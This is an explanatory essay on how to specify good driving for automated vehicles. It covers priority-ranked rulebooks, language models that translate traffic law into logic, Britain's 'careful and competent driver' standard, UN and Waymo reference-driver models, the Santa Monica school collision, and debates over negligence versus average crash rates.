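Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe the method used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule gives a possible outcome a violation score, which is 0 if the car complies and increases with the severity of the violation. For a speed limit, the score might be the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, it might be the energy transferred to their bodies, so a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes to lower the score.

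A rulebook ranks these rules by priority. The planner compares two paths on the highest rule first and moves to the next rule only if the paths tie. This is called lexicographic order because a dictionary sorts words the same way, letter by letter.

Suppose a van blocks most of a lane beside a solid line, and the planner has four options. The rules are listed in order of priority from left to right.

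| Path | Collision | Stuck behind the van | Missing clearance | Time over the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0 m | 0 s |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 0.6 m | 0 s |
| Cross the line when the other lane is empty | 0 | 0 | 0 m | 3 s |
| Cross the line into an oncoming car | 1 | 0 | 0 m | 3 s |

The first rule eliminates the last path, and the second eliminates waiting. Under the third, the clearance rule, crossing the line is better than squeezing past, so the car crosses. It breaks the rule about the line because it cannot satisfy all four rules. If the line rule ranked above the clearance rule, the car would squeeze past instead. Censi and colleagues got both results from a planner by swapping these two rules.

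A weighted cost could give the same answer:

cost = 1,000 × collision + 100 × stuck + 10 × missing metres + 1 × seconds over the line

Waiting has a penalty of 100, squeezing past has a penalty of 6, and crossing into the empty lane has a penalty of 3, so the car crosses. But if the van is the first of five parked vehicles and passing them takes 8 seconds, the penalty for crossing rises to 8 and the car squeezes past instead. Weights that seemed reasonable for one van produce a different policy for a row of five vehicles. In a rulebook, no amount of time over the line can outweigh a lack of clearance.

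That rigidity is also the main weakness of rulebooks. The same ranking would keep a car in the oncoming lane for a minute to gain one more centimetre of clearance. Measured quantities rarely tie exactly, so the lower rules, which only break ties, may hardly ever matter. If the top rule scored the probability of a collision, a car would stay parked forever to avoid even a negligible risk.

The ranking also involves ethical choices. In one experiment, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, and the car cannot stop in time. When all collisions count equally, the planner swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and hits the other vehicle more slowly. When avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle there harder. A company might prefer this ranking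 for legal reasons, but the people in both vehicles probably would not.

Censi and colleagues therefore want public debate and regulation to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability. A rulebook can leave other rules unranked so that manufacturers can order them as they like. nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

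### A planner that breaks rules in order of priority

Halder and colleagues built a planner that keeps the ranking but makes it much less sensitive to tiny differences. It takes over only when the car's normal planner cannot find a path that satisfies every rule and repairing the path has also failed.

The main change is to sort violations into a few levels. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or by 1 km/h might fall in the same level, while exceeding it by 10 km/h would fall in a higher one. In the example below, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in the lane third.

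| Path | Collision (0–1) | Lack of progress (0–6) | Leaving the lane (0–3) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Passes, gets furthest and does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in its lane without a collision | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Stays in its lane and hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The planner packs the levels into a single binary number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. In this example, that amounts to:

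combined = 32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + leaving the lane

This is again a weighted sum, but the lower rules can never outweigh the higher ones because their levels are capped. The worst score for leaving the lane is 3, which is less than the score for one level of progress, and the two rules together score at most 27, which is less than the score for one collision. The planner has a single number to minimise, so it can use standard optimisation methods.

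Someone still has to set the boundaries between levels. When two paths fall into the same level on the highest-priority rule, the planner uses a lower-priority rule to choose between them, so it may pick the path that is slightly worse on the highest-priority one.

Someone also has to choose how to rank the rules. If progress ranks above staying in the lane, the car can cross a line to get past an obstacle, which suits people who favour planned exceptions to the traffic code. Those who want strict obedience outside emergencies would reverse the two rules wherever the law makes no exception for obstructions. Because the car would be breaking a rule on purpose, Halder and colleagues say a human operator or an automated checker should approve the manoeuvre first. Without approval, the car performs a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

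### Language models as translators

Experts have written most of these formulas by hand. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) describes encoding a whole traffic code as arduous and notes that researchers often start with a subset, such as motorway rules. Language models could speed up the work.

In *TR2MTL*, Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) gave a language model step-by-step examples of translating traffic rules into metric temporal logic. They report high accuracy even with a few examples, but they intend a human to stay involved.

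Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tried to do without the human. They translated 20 rules into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. The rules come from German court decisions about a single road marking, the solid white line. Their prompt takes the model through four stages:

1. Identify who does what, under which conditions, and whether the rule requires, forbids or permits it.
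2. Describe the scene, including facts that the rule leaves unsaid, such as that the line separates opposing traffic.
3. Turn the description into logical conditions.
4. Output the code with an explanation that a person can check.

Human reviewers judged 15 of the 20 translations (75%) correct. Asking for code directly, with 19 worked examples, gave 60%, and first rewording the rules in simplified, more logical English gave 55%. The lead over the direct method is only three rules, so it could be due to chance. The study used GPT-4.1, now an old model, and current models may do better.

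The errors are informative whatever the exact rate:

- **"And" for "or".** The direct method turned a lane for traffic going straight on or turning left into a lane for traffic doing both.
- **Lost reasons.** If a lane is too narrow to overtake without crossing the line, the driver must not start overtaking. All three methods failed to connect the narrow lane to the prohibition.
- **Lost time.** "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a prohibition with no end, because Prolog has no built-in "until".
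- **Undefined terms.** The model often produced a predicate called "safe distance" without saying what distance is safe.
- **Missing priorities.** The model captured many exceptions introduced by "unless", but did not consistently record which of two conflicting rules takes precedence.

A translation that contains an undefined term can pass review because it is faithful to the law. One of the 20 rules allows a driver to cross the line "only in exceptional cases", and a translation that repeats this phrase is correct but doesn't help a planner. Zin and colleagues conclude that full automation would need outside sources for the values of such terms, and that experts remain essential for checking the results.

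A car could also consult the law while driving. The 2025 survey describes an experimental system that does this. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, the system looks up the relevant rule and uses a language model to infer that the car should stop. The car must also work out when it may go again, which is harder.

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) gives the language model less control. The model ranks possible actions, such as stopping or changing lanes, and ordinary software converts each one into temporal logic. The software then combines the action with formal traffic rules to check whether the car can carry it out without breaking them or hitting anything. The car takes the highest-ranked action that passes, or follows a fail-safe plan if none does. The car therefore won't take an illegal action even if the language model ranks it first, provided that the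 formal rules are right and the software correctly predicts what other road users will do.

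## The careful and competent driver as a standard

Formal traffic rules cover only the situations that their writers thought to describe. Another way to specify good driving is to compare the car with a good human driver in whatever situation arises. This standard needs no specific rule for a loose horse on the road, because a good driver would slow down for it. British law makes this comparison and describes the good driver as "careful and competent". That phrase is already the legal benchmark for human drivers in Britain, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

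### The self-driving test

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle that satisfies the "self-driving test". Its designers must intend it to travel autonomously, which means that equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to step in immediately. It must also be capable of doing so "safely and legally", in the places and circumstances where it will drive. The Act defines both words:

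- safely: "to an acceptably safe standard"
- legally: "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction"

The first definition is nearly circular, so the Act requires the minister to publish a statement of safety principles that makes it more specific. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that Britain's roads are safer with the vehicles than without them. The first aim sets a standard of driving, while the second concerns total harm.

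The definition of "legally" allows for some lawbreaking, unlike a hard constraint. But once a vehicle is on the road, a single traffic infraction, such as a rolling stop, gives the minister grounds to change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation without the company's agreement. The minister does not have to use this power, so a company can't tell from the Act how many infractions it could commit before losing its authorisation.

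### Ten principles and no number

The Department for Transport published the draft principles in June 2026, in a consultation called *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Law Commissions had earlier considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause a fault accident, and an improvement on the average driver. Respondents could not agree on one, so the Commissions left the choice to ministers.

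The draft sets the standard as "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act permits. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this was too low for machines that never get tired. The department replies that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one could delay the safety benefits. The department also wants to match a draft UN regulation on automated driving, which uses the same comparison. The standard is still higher than average driving, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones.

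Under the ten draft principles, a vehicle should, among other things:

- follow traffic law and the Highway Code
- predict and respond to hazards "proactively"
- adapt to the road and the weather
- behave predictably
- be considerate around people such as children and cyclists
- operate only within the limits of its design

A program could not evaluate any of these as true or false. The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and rejected it. British trials are too small to produce significant results, and collision statistics arrive too late to help a minister decide whether to authorise a vehicle.

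Officials could apply the standard by judging how the vehicle drives. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess people. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping. RDW defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This definition identifies people who can apply the standard, but doesn't turn it into a formula.

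The last principle requires any data about human drivers to come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules". That could exclude a lot of ordinary driving, since most of the vehicles recorded on German motorways broke at least one formalised rule.

The standard does not yet apply to any car, because the minister cannot authorise one until both Houses of Parliament approve the principles. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, reports that the consultation ran until 9 September and that the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from a transport technology body, supports the draft. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, reports that the full framework is expected in late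 2027.

### A driver made of five numbers

Engineers who want to test a car against a good driver thousands of times in simulation need a good driver they can simulate. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, contains one. Its guidance uses a simple model of a competent and careful driver to separate the collisions that an automated car should prevent from those it may not be able to. The inputs are the speeds and positions of the two vehicles, and the output is a braking response. For a vehicle cutting in from the next lane, the model uses these values:

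| Part of the response | Value |
|---|---|
| The other vehicle's sideways drift before the driver perceives a risk | 0.375 m |
| Time to evaluate the risk | 0.4 s |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 s |
| Time for braking to reach full strength | 0.6 s |
| Full braking | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s² |

Suppose the other vehicle is travelling 10 m/s (36 km/h) slower than the automated car.

1. The modelled driver does nothing for 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.15 seconds, and the gap shrinks by 11.5 m.
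2. While the braking builds up, the gap shrinks by another 5.5 m.
3. Under full braking, it shrinks by 3.9 m before the two speeds match.
4. The driver therefore needs a gap of about 21 m when the other vehicle's drift reaches 0.375 m.

If the gap is 22 m, the modelled driver avoids the collision, so the automated car should too. If it is 20 m, the modelled driver hits the other vehicle. Because the standard is based on human ability, an automated car that does the same is still acceptable, even if it could have avoided the collision by braking half a second sooner.

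Japan proposed this model, and governments adopted it through the UN body that writes vehicle regulations. They later added a second model from the European Commission's research centre. This one rates danger on a scale, so the modelled driver can brake gently before a situation becomes critical. The choice of model therefore affects which collisions count as preventable.

### Waymo's reference drivers

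The UN model starts timing the driver's response at a fixed drift of 0.375 m, but many conflicts have no such clear starting point. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes a solution that Engström and colleagues proposed in 2022, in which timing starts when the driver first gets surprising evidence of a conflict. The driver responds once enough of this evidence has built up.

Waymo uses this idea in NIEON ("Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict"), which models a sober driver who is always watching the hazard. NIEON focuses on when a human might react (Waymo, 2026). Its successor, the Reference Driver (ReD), also models what the driver does next.

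ReD is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep surprise low. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describe the underlying model, which repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the other vehicle's position and speed from how large it looks and how fast it seems to grow. Growth too slow for a person to notice has no effect.
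2. Generate many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring those that follow traffic rules.
3. Check how well the current plan suits those paths, and add any mismatch to a running total of surprise.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, compare a limited number of new plans. The best one balances speed, lane position, smoothness, safety margins, and the chance and severity of a collision.
5. Carry out the plan, allowing 0.2 seconds for moving a foot between pedals.

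The model outputs a full manoeuvre, including when the driver brakes or steers and how hard. In one simulation, the car ahead brakes suddenly while the modelled driver follows 1.5 seconds behind at 15 m/s. Perceiving the braking takes 0.6 seconds, the surprise builds up for another 0.6 and the pedals add 0.2, for a total response time of 1.4 seconds. Unlike the fixed delay in the UN model, this time tends to be longer when the gap is longer and the situation less urgent, as it is for people.

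The researchers, from Waymo and Delft University of Technology, set the parameters by hand to reproduce human behaviour in two kinds of conflict: a car braking ahead and an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane. They then tested the same values on a third kind, in which a car turns into the driver's path at a junction. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can examine these choices.

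A model that reproduces human behaviour also reproduces human crashes. In a driving simulator in Leeds, most participants collided when the oncoming car crossed at a medium angle and headed straight for them. The model collided in 82.3% of its attempts, and in 51.6% when Schumann and colleagues let it consider ten times as many plans. The limit on planning is realistic, but the choice of limit also affects how many crashes would count as excusable under the benchmark.

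Waymo presents ReD as a "careful and competent" driver, but a model can match what people typically do in an emergency without showing what a good driver should do. An official applying the British standard could reasonably ask for a driver who does better than most of the Leeds participants.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) draws on video from the school and the car. At about 8:30 am, the car dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road, between it and a large SUV stopped ahead.

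The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had come from its left, so had almost cleared its path. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries that did not require transport to hospital. The car stopped almost immediately, and a remote assistance agent called 911 before directing it to the side of the road. Cruise's robotaxi, by contrast, had pulled over before anyone could assess the scene.

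Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car hit the pedestrian at under 6 mph. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The model was presumably NIEON, since Waymo did not announce ReD until June.

The large difference in impact speed comes from a small difference in timing. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², the modelled human starts braking only about a quarter of a second after the Waymo. A computer could plausibly react that much sooner.

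However, Waymo's comparison assumes the human driver also starts at 17 mph. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation five days after the crash into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". It mentions the drop-off hour, other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. A careful driver might have expected a child to get out of a car there and driven more slowly.

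Waymo's figures imply that if its car had been travelling at 15 mph when the girl appeared at the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching her. Under steady braking, the distance needed to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. This difference is 17² − 6² = 253 for slowing from 17 to 6 mph, and 15² = 225 for stopping completely from 15 mph.

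The table extends this to the modelled human, assuming a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and the same braking rate as before.

| Speed when the girl appears | Waymo's impact speed | Modelled human's impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Just under 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | About 9 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The 17 mph row contains Waymo's figures, and the rest is a rough calculation. A slower car would also have been somewhere else when the girl ran out. Still, a person driving at 13 mph could have done better than the Waymo did at 17, despite reacting later.

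It's less clear that a careful driver would have chosen 13 mph. The Waymo was already well below the 25 mph limit, although a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* adds that, according to police, the girl crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard. And a car can't drive slowly enough to rule out every such collision, since Mobileye's worst-case calculation for a row of parked cars gave a speed below walking pace. But the queue outside a school at drop-off time was a specific warning, and slowing to 13 mph for a block adds only a few seconds. On the published facts, NHTSA's question seems a better test of careful driving than Waymo's comparison.

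ReD could in principle address that question. Waymo says ReD can model how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids getting into a conflict. But the three tests in the paper all involve other vehicles, and none includes a child hidden behind cars. In the test with the braking car, the modelled driver's preferred speed is the speed at which the simulation starts. To model a careful driver outside a school, someone would have to decide how much a queue of cars should lower that preferred speed.

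Both federal investigations were still open in June 2026, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). The NTSB's account does not give a probable cause.

### A reasonable driver or a lower average

Waymo often responds to criticism of individual incidents by citing its low overall crash rates. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that a low average crash rate cannot excuse negligent driving. They define negligence as failing to take the care that a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. In their view, if a human would be negligent for driving through a red light and killing a pedestrian, a computer driver that does the same should also be considered negligent, and its manufacturer should be responsible.

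Their main argument is that the law judges conduct case by case. Someone who saves 1,000 lives gets no "coupon for one free homicide", and 40 years of perfect driving does not excuse a drunk driver who runs a red light. A court may consider a good record when choosing a penalty, but not when deciding guilt.

Averages can also hide who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but all the remaining victims are children getting on or off school buses. Few people would accept that. The safety charity RoSPA made a milder version of this point when it warned the British government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences.

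The comparison can also mislead because a new robotaxi in good weather has advantages over a 12-year-old car in snow that have nothing to do with its software. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet whose automatic emergency brakes make it safer than average, even though its driving software makes it more dangerous than the same car driven by a human.

One reply is that delaying deployment also kills people. In a 2017 report that Koopman and Widen discuss, Kalra and Groves argued for deploying automated cars once they are even slightly safer than human drivers. If a fleet prevents many deaths but causes a few through negligent driving, keeping it off the road leaves more people dead. Koopman and Widen agree that automated cars must reduce total harm, but they deny that this is enough. Their position is most convincing when the company can fix the negligent driving at reasonable cost, because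 the public can then have the fix without giving up the lives saved.

Another reply is that averages have become more informative since 2024. Koopman and Widen were writing when robotaxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each, far too few to measure deaths. Waymo has now driven 271 million miles, enough to show a clear difference from human drivers in serious injuries. Deaths remain harder to compare because, at the US rate Koopman and Widen cite of one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have fewer than four over that distance.

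The reasonable-driver test also needs some statistics. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week will eventually do something negligent, so Koopman and Widen call for "vanishingly small amounts" of negligent driving, and someone has to decide how small that is. The British definition of "legally" uses the phrase "acceptably low risk", which likewise leaves open how low the risk must be. A court can decide whether one act was negligent without such a number, but a regulator needs one to decide whether to authorise a fleet.

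The test could also be too lenient if it considered only fault. Koopman and Widen give the example of a robotaxi fleet that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars, with the other driver to blame every time. They would require the fleet to do better than human drivers both in crashes that are its fault and in crashes overall. They also expect computer drivers to allow for other people's foreseeable mistakes, such as speeding or crossing the street outside a crosswalk.

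### Coverage and predictability

Comparing an autonomous vehicle with a careful and competent driver handles most of the cases where simpler definitions fail. Such a driver rolls over a plastic bag, doesn't force their way into a tight gap, and waits for a stopped school bus. With this standard, specification writers don't have to foresee each of these situations and write a predicate for it.

The word "competent" also excludes a car that is too cautious to be useful. Wolmar (2026), in *London is the big test for driverless cars*, describes overtaking a test car, with a safety driver on board, that had stopped in the middle of a one-way road, apparently because it could not determine whether a car that was parking was in its way. The test car hit nothing and may have broken no rule, but a driving examiner would probably have failed it.

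The drawback of this standard is that a developer can't be sure in advance whether a car's driving will meet it. Engineers can calculate an RSS safe distance before the car goes on the road, but not whether an official will consider 17 mph too fast beside a queue of cars. In Santa Monica, investigators had video of the collision and the car's speed, and the main disagreement was about what a careful driver would have done.

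Driver models make the verdict more predictable, but they bring back the gaps in coverage. The UN model is precise to the nearest metre when another vehicle cuts in, but it doesn't cover children near schools. ReD covers more situations, but its results depend on parameters that its developers chose, and one of those developers is the company whose cars it assesses.

Regulators could publish their decisions with reasons, which would make the standard more predictable without reducing it to a model. For example, a ruling that a careful driver passes a school drop-off queue at no more than 13 mph would give every developer a number to use. But it would also be a new written rule, and engineers would have to define "school drop-off queue".
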